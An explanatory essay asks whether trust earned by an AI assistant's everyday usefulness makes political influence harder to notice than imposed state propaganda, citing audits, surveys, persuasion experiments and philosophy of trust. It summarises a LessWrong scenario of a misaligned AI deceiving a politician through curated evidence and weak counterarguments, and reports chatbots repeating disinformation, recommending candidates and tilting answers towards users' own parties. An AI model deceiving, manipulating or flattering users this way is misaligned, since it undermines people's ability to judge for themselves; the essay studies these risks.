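# Chosen AI advisers and imposed state propaganda: is influence harder to notice when trust is earned by being useful?

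## State propaganda and the AI assistant people choose to consult

Propaganda is communication designed to persuade an audience to adopt beliefs or take actions that serve the sender's ends. It need not be false. For much of the twentieth century, the best-known sender was the state, which reached its audience through newspapers, posters, film and radio, and the audience generally knew the source. Many people now also learn about public affairs from AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language), but they use these assistants by choice and mostly for other purposes.

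A factory worker in 1930s Germany hears a minister's radio speech over the canteen loudspeaker. Management has stopped work for it, an announcer has given the minister's name and office, and everyone at the table knows that the government wants their support. Ninety years later, a woman asks an AI assistant to explain a tax proposal. An hour earlier, the same assistant found the broken formula in her spreadsheet, and the totals now add up. She has no particular reason to wonder what the company behind it would like her to think about taxes.

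The woman is invented, but there are real people like her. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who uses ChatGPT for meal planning, job hunting and household tasks. One September evening he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with it. He had raised politics with it before and got a flat refusal. This time ChatGPT replied that it would not tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose.

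The speech in the canteen is *imposed messaging*, communication that a state or other authority sends to people who did not ask for it. The woman's habit is *voluntary reliance*, repeatedly choosing to consult a source because it has proved useful or seems so. Both terms describe how a message arrives, while "propaganda" describes its purpose. A notice telling a town to boil its tap water is therefore imposed messaging but hardly propaganda. Propaganda can also reach people through a source they chose. In late October 2026, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, the disinformation watchdog NewsGuard prompted several AI tools about a Texas Senate candidate, using an unfounded allegation that bore the hallmarks of a Russian campaign. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. When AFP ran its own test later, after fact-checkers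 had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

People have ordinary defences against persuasion. *Source discounting* means giving a message less weight because its sender has a known interest in being believed, as the factory worker does with the minister's employment figures. *Persuasion knowledge*, a term from consumer research, is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how and why. *Epistemic vigilance* is the wider habit of checking whether a speaker is competent and honest. These are separate checks, and a source can pass one without being tested on the other. The mended spreadsheet is good evidence that the assistant is competent with spreadsheets, but no evidence that its account of a tax will be even-handed.

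| | State radio speech | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange? | The state | The user |
| Does the audience know the sender's interest? | Usually: the government wants support | In part: the company wants customers, but what else shapes an answer is hard to see |
| Is the source useful apart from its message? | Somewhat: the same station carries music and weather | Very: it mends formulas, drafts letters, plans meals |
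| Do others hear the same words? | Yes, the whole canteen at once | No, each user gets a separate answer in private |
| How easily can one leave? | Hard in the canteen; at home the listener can switch off, but may find no rival station | Easy: a competitor is a click away, though past conversations stay behind |
| Do errors come to light? | Sometimes, when events contradict the speech | At once for a formula, seldom for a one-sided account of a tax |

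Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models select sources. That makes it hard even for a careful user to know which biases to allow for.

People who hear the same words can compare their reactions to them, so it matters whether an AI assistant gives different users different answers. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2026) tested how much answers vary between users. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. They sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the partisan slant of every answer on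 a seven-point scale, without knowing which answers had drawn on memory. *Slant* here means a consistent tilt in what an answer includes, stresses or omits, even if every statement in it is true. For questions about local election news, the ratings of answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38% of the time. Two answers produced under the same setting differed that much 24% of the time, so memory added to the variation a user would get just by asking twice.

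The row on errors depends on *ground-truth feedback*, which means learning, after taking advice, whether it was correct. Some political answers allow this. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that in the October results, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and errors in 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the testing used a programming interface where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary web version and found similar results.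 Whatever the true error rate, a voter who trusts a wrong deadline is likely to find out, though too late, while someone who reads an explanation of a tax proposal that dwells on the revenue and says little about who pays will probably never notice the imbalance.

### What a person may fail to notice

"Harder to notice" can mean several things, which are easy to confuse in arguments about assistants. A person may not notice that someone is trying to influence her. She may notice the attempt but be wrong about whose interest it serves. Or she may not notice that her own view has changed.

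The factory worker sees the attempt to persuade him and knows whose interest it serves. Even so, after some years of speeches he may hold opinions he would once have rejected and believe he always held them. When a ministry secretly funds a citizens' committee, by contrast, readers can tell that the committee's pamphlet is meant to persuade them, but they don't know the ministry is behind it.

Training data, or a feature that tailors answers to the user, can slant an AI assistant's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Persuasion knowledge doesn't help users notice this slant, because no one is trying to persuade them, but the slant can still change their views. In the Princeton audit, answers with memory on shifted towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. They were at least a point closer to that party 19% of the time and at least a point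 further away 14% of the time. Princeton CITP calls the effect small, the analysis is preliminary, and the shift for Republicans alone is not statistically clear. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the political leaning of the sources cited, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. They attribute the shift to emphasis, which a user can hardly judge without seeing the other version of the answer.

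A chatbot's influence is easier to notice when it openly recommends a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude told an undecided voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Such recommendations may be more common than the Princeton figure suggests. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) described a Yale University study in which about 2,500 people talked freely with one of four chatbots about their state's Senate race. Once users had shared their political positions, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The Princeton team sent fixed single questions, which gave the model much less information for matching a candidate to the user. That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A user who receives a recommendation may still not know why the chatbot favoured that candidate,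 or how much its follow-up questions shaped the positions she gave it.

Each of these failures requires different evidence. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them. They can also tell only some users what an assistant's makers instructed it to do, and see whether knowing this makes a difference. Detecting a change of view requires a record of the earlier view, which almost nobody keeps for themselves. A user's assurance that a chatbot has not influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

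### How many people use assistants, and for what

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Daily use is less common, at 24%, and 51% of adults do not use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). In the same February survey of 5,119 adults, about four in ten said they search for information with chatbots, and 38% of employed adults said they use them for work tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 13% get news from them, and 10% get emotional support.

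Companies can also count messages rather than people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information or advice), "doing" (the user wants a piece of work produced) and "expressing". In a study the company published in 2025, around half of messages were "asking" and around a third were "doing", according to a press account, techyes' *Openai chatgpt user report*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported from the same study that the largest topic was "practical guidance", which includes how-to advice, at 28.3% of chats, and that 73% of conversations had nothing to do with work by June 2025. *How2Everything* (2026) quotes a finer breakdown, with 18.3% for requests for specific information, 10.2% for tutoring and 8.5% for how-to advice. The share for practical guidance seems stable, since *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites a global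 figure of 28.8% from OpenAI's current data series. That series leaves out company accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so it probably understates use for work.

Estimates of how many people use AI for political information vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) put the share of adults asking chatbots for election information at 8%, based on a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. The National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group working with researchers from the Carter Center, reported 40% in the same election season, and both figures can be right.

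Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from how the questions were worded. Pew Research Center asked whether people *are using* chatbots to find out information related to the 2026 elections, which sounds like a question about ongoing use. The 40% counts everyone who had used AI tools for at least one election task, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, so it includes people who did so only once. Some respondents may also have taken "AI tools" to include the AI summaries that now appear above search results, which 65% of Americans report seeing at least sometimes.

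Timing adds to the difference. The National Conference on Citizenship's figure rose from 28% to 40% in two weeks, while the share who looked up candidates for Congress or governor rose from 14% to 25%. Some of that increase is presumably real, since people study their ballots as an election approaches.

The share of people who use chatbots for news or politics depends on how often someone must do so to count as a user. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found in August 2025 that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The total is 25%, or 9% without those who answered "rarely". Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025) found that 53% never used such systems to inform themselves about politics. Nearly half did so at least occasionally, but only 14% several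 times a week.

In the Yale study, 36% of participants asked for help choosing a candidate, but the researchers had recruited only people who already used chatbots weekly. The share is far lower among all adults. Pew Research Center found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for the election, and 40% of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

About one in ten American adults seem to rely on a chatbot for politics with any regularity, and four or more in ten seem to have done so at least once. Even the larger figure may not include people like the woman with the spreadsheet, who asked about a tax while doing other work and might well tell a pollster that evening that she never uses AI for politics.

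In a poll of 1,036 adults in the summer of 2026, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 7% said they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government. This was the lowest figure among fifteen sources, below federal agencies at 11% and the president at 15%. Yet 46% thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, while 22% thought it would make it harder. The woman asked for an explanation of something complicated, and a person can distrust chatbots on politics in general but still take a clear explanation of a tax at face value.

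There are three views on whether she is worse placed than the man in the canteen. The first is that she comes to trust the assistant because it is useful every day and extends that trust to its political answers, so she discounts less and notices less than he did. The second is that choice protects her, because she can compare assistants and abandon one that misleads her, and companies that want to keep her know this. The third is that the two cases differ less than they seem, because state propaganda often came through sources that people liked and used, and users of assistants are warier than the first view assumes.

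## The view that trust earned by usefulness hides influence

An assistant that is right about formulas, recipes and letters gives the woman with the spreadsheet no sign of when to be careful. Some writers think this leaves her in a worse position than the man in the canteen.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, gives an extreme example of this worry. ("Misaligned" systems have aims that their makers and users did not intend.) It describes an imaginary politician whose AI system is trying to convince her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She has learned to listen to the system, because when she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now her chief of staff remarks that the adviser is hardly ever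 at work, a think tank's graphs make his record on foreign policy look poor, and constituents send angry emails. Much of this material comes from the same AI system, and when she asks for the case against the accusation, she gets the weakest arguments available. She has no reason to single this claim out from the hundreds of true ones, because it comes in "the same helpful, authoritative packaging as everything else".

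In the story, the author assumes systems that outperform people at every remote job, make AI research a hundred times faster, and lie on purpose, and leaves out any safeguards. Such a system could talk most people into something slightly outlandish, such as dropping a loyal adviser, but perhaps not into believing that 1+1=3. The part that applies to a present-day chatbot is the explanation of why the politician believes what she reads. She is less reluctant than a salesman's customer because believing the system has worked well for her so far, and because rivals who trust theirs will work faster than she can if she checks everything.

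In *AI and Trust*, a talk given in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that people confuse two kinds of trust. They trust a friend because they know her and believe she means well, and they trust the post office because laws and technology make it predictable. He warns against treating companies as friends, which he expects people to do far more with AI, because it will talk to them in their own language and hold a great deal of information about their lives. He compares AI assistants to search engines and online shops, which he calls "double agents" because they work for the user while also serving owners who sell places in the results. He asks whether a chatbot explaining a political issue would lean towards the company's position, or towards whichever party gave the company the most money, and he thinks its conversational manner would help to hide this. This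 is a prediction by analogy, and he does not report a case of a chatbot doing it.

Schneier attributes the problem to users mistaking an assistant for a friend, so for him product design matters. Companies could make this mistake less common by making assistants look less like people and more like search engines. In the LessWrong essay, the problem doesn't depend on that mistake, because trusting the system is sensible on nearly every occasion. A less humanlike interface would therefore change little.

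### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that these writers share has four premises:

1. Usefulness builds trust.
2. Trust lowers checking.
3. Trust won in one domain carries over to others.
4. When people check less, slant goes unseen.

If all of them hold, an assistant that is good with formulas can give a biased account of a tax, and the user will neither notice the bias nor correct for it.

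Usefulness can build trust only if people can tell that an answer was useful, which is easy with a formula, and only if their trust starts low enough to rise. *Earned trust*, which rises because a source has proved helpful or correct, differs from *default trust*, which people give at first contact. If most users believe a chatbot from the first day, its usefulness may explain why they keep using it, but not why they believe it.

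This view rests on three assumptions. The first is that people were checking what they read before they came to trust the assistant, since otherwise trust could not make them check less. The second is that people form something like a single opinion of the assistant, so that trust earned on spreadsheets carries over to politics. Experiments on track records bear on whether they do. The third is that checking would have revealed the slant, which is less obvious than it sounds. If it would not have, reduced checking does not explain why the slant goes unnoticed.

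### Why trusting means not looking

Whether trust lowers checking looks like a question for psychologists, but some philosophers have come close to making it part of what trust is.

In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier begins by separating trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while not expecting them to. A trusts B with some valued thing, C, and B needs discretion over how to look after it. People let surgeons and plumbers decide what needs doing because they could not decide it themselves.

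This discretion makes abuse possible. A plumber who does bad work can pass it off as an honest judgement, keep the customer's trust and do it again. Baier describes the special risk in trusting as vulnerability to "not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". A written explanation leaves room for the same abuse, because anyone explaining a tax leaves out most of what they could say about it.

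People do not usually decide to trust, either. According to Baier, trust often grows slowly, without a clear beginning, and people notice it as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or bad. The woman with the spreadsheet probably could not name the day she stopped checking the totals.

Baier also offers a moral test. A relation of trust is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. A company that keeps its users by being useful passes this test, because users can know this and keep using the product. It would fail if it relied on users never wondering who had shaped its chatbot's political answers.

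Her account fits a chatbot imperfectly, because a chatbot may have no good will to depend on. She does allow for trust in firms and nations, so perhaps the user is trusting the company. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, avoids this difficulty by describing a kind of trust that people can have in things. To trust a source on some subject, in his sense, is to have an unquestioning attitude toward what it says about that subject. People with this attitude tend to accept each answer at once, and they also tend to dismiss occasions for wondering whether they should. They can still come to doubt the source, but only for stronger reasons than they would need if they were weighing each answer.

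One of his examples comes from rock climbing. A beginner may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still worry about hers halfway up a wall. Arno Ilgner, who has written on the mental side of climbing, recommends that she climb a little above her last anchor point and jump off, repeatedly, until she is bored. By then her evidence that the rope will hold has become a confidence so complete that she no longer thinks about the rope and can attend to the climb. Each spreadsheet that an AI adviser fixes builds the user's trust in the same way.

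Nguyen does not think an unquestioning attitude is foolish. Nobody has the attention to question everything, and he writes that the attitude exists "to create efficiency by removing checks". So anyone who tells people to use assistants but stay on their guard is asking them to give up some of the efficiency they use assistants for.

People can also be sceptical in general and trusting in practice. Nguyen imagines a researcher called Esi who studies the failings of memory and accepts that her own is no exception, yet never doubts what she remembers eating for breakfast. Similarly, the low trust in chatbots that AP-NORC found may be a poor guide to how many people question the answer in front of them.

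Unlike a rope, a chatbot can change without its user knowing, which makes the problem worse. Nguyen points out that Google Search can change in this way. The company behind a chatbot can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight, and the user's trust is then based on the record of a system she is no longer using.

### What a hundred good answers prove

It may be reasonable not to check here, because a long run of good answers is good evidence that a source is on one's side. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier took trust to include belief in the other's competence as well as their good will. A record of good answers supports these two beliefs to very different degrees.

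The economist Joel Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how people become credible to someone who is unsure of their motives. His model runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision maker depends, round after round, on an adviser who has information she lacks. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She has only an estimate of the odds.
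2. In each round the adviser makes a report and she acts on it. Some rounds matter more than others.
3. Afterwards she learns whether the report was true, and she revises her estimate.
4. A friend tells the truth. So does an enemy while the stakes are low, because a lie would gain him little and would cost him her belief in every later round.
5. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies and takes the gain. She now knows what he is and stops listening.

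People become credible, Sobel writes, "by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services". An enemy can do both.

A true report is therefore evidence of friendship only if an enemy might have lied in that round. Suppose the woman starts out 90% sure that her assistant is loyal, meaning that its answers serve her purposes and not someone else's, and then gets 100 good answers. If a disloyal assistant would also have given 100 good answers, they are no evidence of loyalty, and she should still be 90% sure. If a disloyal one would have given a bad answer 1% of the time, its chance of giving 100 good ones is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Her initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of loyalty are then divided by 0.37, which gives about 25 to 1, so she should be about 96% sure.

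Even that small gain assumes that she notices every slip and that a slip could have come in any of the answers.

| What a disloyal assistant would do | Her confidence in its loyalty after 100 answers that all looked good |
|---|---|
| Give good answers every time | 90% |
| Slip 1% of the time, and she always notices | 96% |
| Slip 1% of the time, and she notices one slip in ten | 91% |
| Slip 1% of the time but only on politics, the subject of 5 of the 100 answers, and she always notices | Just over 90% |

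She can learn about the assistant's competence much faster than about its loyalty, because helpfulness is much weaker evidence of loyalty. If she starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to get formulas right 99% of the time or 80% of the time, then seeing twenty correct formulas in a row would make her nearly 99% sure she has the better one, since that assistant is about 70 times as likely to produce such a run.

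The calculation is the same even if nobody intends to mislead her. An assistant with an unintended bias in its political answers will get formulas right as often as an even-handed one, so correct formulas are no evidence of whether an assistant is politically biased.

Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, found something similar for experts whose ability and bias are both uncertain. An expert who cares enough about her reputation may report truthfully. When she does, the client learns about her ability but not her bias. The client makes better decisions now but may end up with worse experts later.

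A cautious user might begin with small questions and work up to larger ones, but an enemy of the kind Sobel describes passes every small test. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that stakes rise over time in a repeated game of advice when the potential conflict of interest is large. Their model assumes that the person taking the advice knows how large the conflict is, which the user of an assistant does not know.

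Sobel's model also assumes that the truth comes out after each round, which fits advice about spreadsheets better than advice about taxes. Suppose an enemy stands to gain 100 units from future lies and would lose all of it if exposed. If exposure is certain, he will not tell any lie worth less than 100. If only one lie in twenty is exposed, his expected loss is 5, and he will tell any lie worth more than that. With most political and moral advice, the truth also rarely comes out, so the model doesn't show that such advice is safe on small matters, and the decision maker may never discover the lies and stop listening.

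### Can trust stay in one domain?

One might object that the argument fails because sensible people trust a source for some things and not for others. On Baier's account, A trusts B with a particular thing, C, and not with everything. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him, however good his intentions. Nguyen likewise notes that patients who trust a doctor do not trust her to play jazz. The woman could trust her assistant with formulas and give its remarks on taxation no more weight than a plumber's.

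A patient can tell from a doctor's profession where to stop relying on the doctor's advice. An AI assistant has no profession, and it answers questions about formulas and taxes in the same window and tone, often within one conversation. Some carry-over of trust is reasonable, because an assistant that explains a formula clearly will probably explain a tax clearly too, since both draw on much the same skill. But a clear explanation doesn't show that the assistant is even-handed, and to act on that difference a user would have to judge clarity and even-handedness separately while busy with something else.

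Baier herself came to doubt that trust divides up so neatly. She observed that there are people we would not trust with anything, and that we don't reach this distrust by considering each possible thing and refusing it. She called what her three-part account had left out the "ghost of plain trust". If people can distrust someone as a whole, they can presumably trust someone that way too.

The LessWrong essay's argument depends on trust carrying over from one domain to another. Its author wrote in reply to a reader that AI systems would win trust by visibly succeeding "in a broad set of domains". That is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it, and neither philosopher's account can establish how often people extend trust in this way.

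### If she did check

A made-up fact is easy to catch once somebody looks. One reader of the LessWrong essay mentioned a British police force that banned an Israeli team's fans from a football match. Its decision cited an earlier visit by the team to Britain that an AI tool had invented. The force missed the error, but outsiders can look up a football fixture.

Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* helps explain why slant is harder to catch. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words, but whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it, so a speaker can deceive without lying. A slanted account of a tax misleads a reader who assumes that it includes everything important, and the more she trusts the source, the more readily she will assume this. Nguyen takes an empty phone calendar to mean that he has no appointments. Similarly, if an assistant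 doesn't mention who pays the tax, someone who trusts it may assume that there is little to know.

This is also a problem for the argument, because if even a suspicious reader would have missed the slant, then trust is not what hid it. The argument is stronger if it rests on source discounting. The factory worker cannot tell which of the minister's employment figures is false either, but he discounts all of them. A user who trusts her assistant does not discount what it tells her, so she is unprotected even against slant that no checking would have uncovered. Experiments that hide an assistant's purpose from some of its users can show how much discounting protects people.

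Another reader of the LessWrong essay objected that politicians have always had slanted advisers. Technical experts, the reader argued, overstate the threats in their own field, have political leanings and hold a good deal of influence, yet democracies have survived. The author answered that such advisers found it hard to sway many decision makers at once, and that the decision makers still did nearly all of the important thinking about whether to believe them. An AI system, the author added, would also be summarising the documents and conversations they needed for a second opinion. The reader came to agree that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a system that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for it, since hardly anything in the story depended on the system being good at persuading.

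Politicians also have some idea of their advisers' biases. A minister expects a general to overstate military threats and can allow for it. Chatbot users have no such rule of thumb, and a correction that works for one user may not work for another. If the small shift towards the user's own party in the Princeton audit is real, a Democrat and a Republican would need to correct for it in opposite directions.

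## The view that choice and competition protect users

People who think users are fairly safe point out that users can question an assistant or leave it. If the woman with the spreadsheet starts to wonder whether her assistant told her everything about the tax, she can ask it for the case against the proposal, put the same question to a competitor, or cancel her subscription. The man in the canteen could do none of this over lunch. They add that users choose the subject. An assistant that kept steering spreadsheet questions towards tax policy would annoy its customers, which the company behind it has good reason to avoid.

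This view also relies on a claim about people, which is that they check what they hear well enough to recognise bad advice.

### How well people check

In their 2010 article "Epistemic Vigilance", Dan Sperber and six colleagues give an evolutionary argument that people don't believe everything they hear. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening on average, and they would stop. People do still listen, so Sperber and his colleagues infer that they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Listeners check the speaker, and they also check the content against what they already believe.

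Most of this checking takes little effort. Sperber and his colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still react when somebody swerves. If this is right, Nguyen's climber, who has stopped thinking about her rope, is a poor model for a trusting listener. Even if the woman no longer deliberately checks her assistant's answers, she may still notice one that seems wrong.

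Hugo Mercier, one of the six, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people make the mistake of rejecting good information more often than that of accepting bad information, and that tired or distracted people become stubborn rather than gullible. He also argues that most propaganda, advertising and campaigning fails, and that the messages that do spread mainly match what people were already inclined to think.

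Both kinds of check are hard to apply to an assistant. The woman can see little of the company's incentives beyond its wish to keep her as a customer, so she cannot easily judge whether it means well. Checking content works by finding conflicts with existing beliefs, so it misses omissions, which don't conflict with anything. Answers that lean towards what she already thinks will pass most easily.

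### Receiving a message and accepting it

Even a persuasive message changes nobody's mind if nobody hears it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller distinguished receiving a political message from accepting it. The share of people a message persuades is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* to argue that most research on AI persuasion had skipped the first step. Their first experiment compared a chatbot arguing for lower college fees for illegal immigrants with a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video were level on acceptance, with each raising support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

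It was much harder to reach people with the chatbot than with a non-skippable YouTube advert, because people have to agree to a conversation. The researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and one version offered them a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 wrote at least two messages.

| | Share who receive the message | Share of those persuaded a month later | People who must see the advert to persuade one |
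|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | All | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Paid invitation to a chatbot | 0.9% | 5% | About 2,300 |
| Assistant the user has already asked | All | 5%, if its maker had told it to persuade | None (one user in 20 persuaded) |

The first two rows use the researchers' own assumptions, under which persuading one voter would cost an estimated $100 with YouTube adverts and between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, depending on the recruitment method. These assumptions favour the chatbot. The researchers assumed its effect would be as large in real life as in the experiment, but cut the effect of the adverts to 1% of the experimental figure, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of the adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter.

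The last row of the table is hypothetical, but it shows where the argument fails. The difficulty of getting people to opt in protects them from a campaign that has to recruit strangers to talk to its chatbot, but not from the company whose assistant they already use, because they start those conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots and came to trust them.

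### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Newer AI models have overtaken the ones in that experiment on acceptance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The four models in its first experiment raised support on immigration by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. The comparison is imperfect, since the advert lasted under a minute and the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. But a person who asks an assistant about a policy also gets a long answer.

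Adverts are also a low bar. In a study first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against people who persuade others for money or for trophies. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The attitude experiments worked as follows:

1. A participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100.
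2. A website matched them at random with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. Others chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, as a control.
3. They exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes.
4. They rated the proposal again.

The human side had several advantages. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten proposals, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation on average. The best performers could win £1,000. Most of the canvassers had held thousands of conversations on the job.

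| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points out of 100 | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, though the improvement in their own scores could have been chance. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half.

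Speed matters because it allows the AI to make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. For both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

The results for donations were similar. In a separate experiment, an AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

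These results fit poorly with Mercier's view, because whatever vigilance people exercised didn't pick out falsehoods during the chat. If people screened out bad claims, false ones should have persuaded them less, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of mind. People were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

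Choice and competition may have protected participants after the conversations. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. Participants may have heard opposing arguments in the meantime or drifted back to their old opinions. One conversation had little lasting effect, but people who rely on an assistant return to it every week, which nobody in the study did.

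In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much outside them as some people fear. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside a study somebody has to win people's attention first. Simon thinks this is difficult, and that changing a settled opinion is even harder.

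This is a good reason to doubt that a party could swing an election with a chatbot voters have never heard of, but it is less reassuring about a popular assistant, which already has its users' attention. Simon's point about settled opinions still applies to popular assistants, but many people have no settled opinion on a tax proposal they have just asked one to explain.

Simon also says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A person reading 37 claims in 15 minutes can inspect few of them, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive.

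### ChatGPT before and after the midterms

In all these experiments, researchers told an AI to persuade. Ordinary assistants usually have no such instruction, and their makers have commercial reasons to avoid looking partisan. The Princeton CITP audits of ChatGPT users' own accounts give some idea of how such assistants behave in practice.

Before the November 2026 vote, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate when users asked for voting advice. When someone worried about the cost of living asked whom to vote for in Texas, it described the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. Princeton CITP found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. OpenAI had built the nonprofit's material into ChatGPT for the election. A company worried about its reputation might well act this way.

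About a week after the vote, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users in the same five states, changing questions to the past tense where that made sense. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576, and no answer to a request for voting advice cited Democracy Works. When one question mentioned corporate corruption in Texas, ChatGPT first called the Democrat James Talarico the closest match, then gave a table of only his positions. Most of the recommendations favoured Democrats.

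Half of the 34 came with memory on and half with it off, so stored information about the users doesn't explain the change. Princeton CITP cannot tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. In either case, its restraint on one question was a poor predictor of how it would answer a very similar one a week later. Few users would have noticed the change, since few ask an assistant how they should have voted.

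The slant towards the user's own party also reappeared, though less clearly. Switching memory on moved answers towards the user's side by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 before the vote. If memory had no such effect, chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about 7% of the time. In the earlier Princeton audit, for example, the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% with memory off to 48% with memory on. For Republican users, the clearest movement was in answers about local news.

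In one way this slant is reassuring. A company trying to spread its own politics would push everyone in the same direction, as the minister on the canteen radio did. An assistant that leans left for Democrats and right for Republicans is poorly suited to that. It looks more like a product of competition, since people tend to enjoy hearing that they are right.

A user who gets an agreeable answer keeps her existing opinion and feels better informed about it, without having heard the strongest objections. Her vigilance is unlikely to help, because the answer fits what she already believes. She is also unlikely to leave, because she has no complaint. If customers prefer agreeable answers, competition will reward the companies that provide them.

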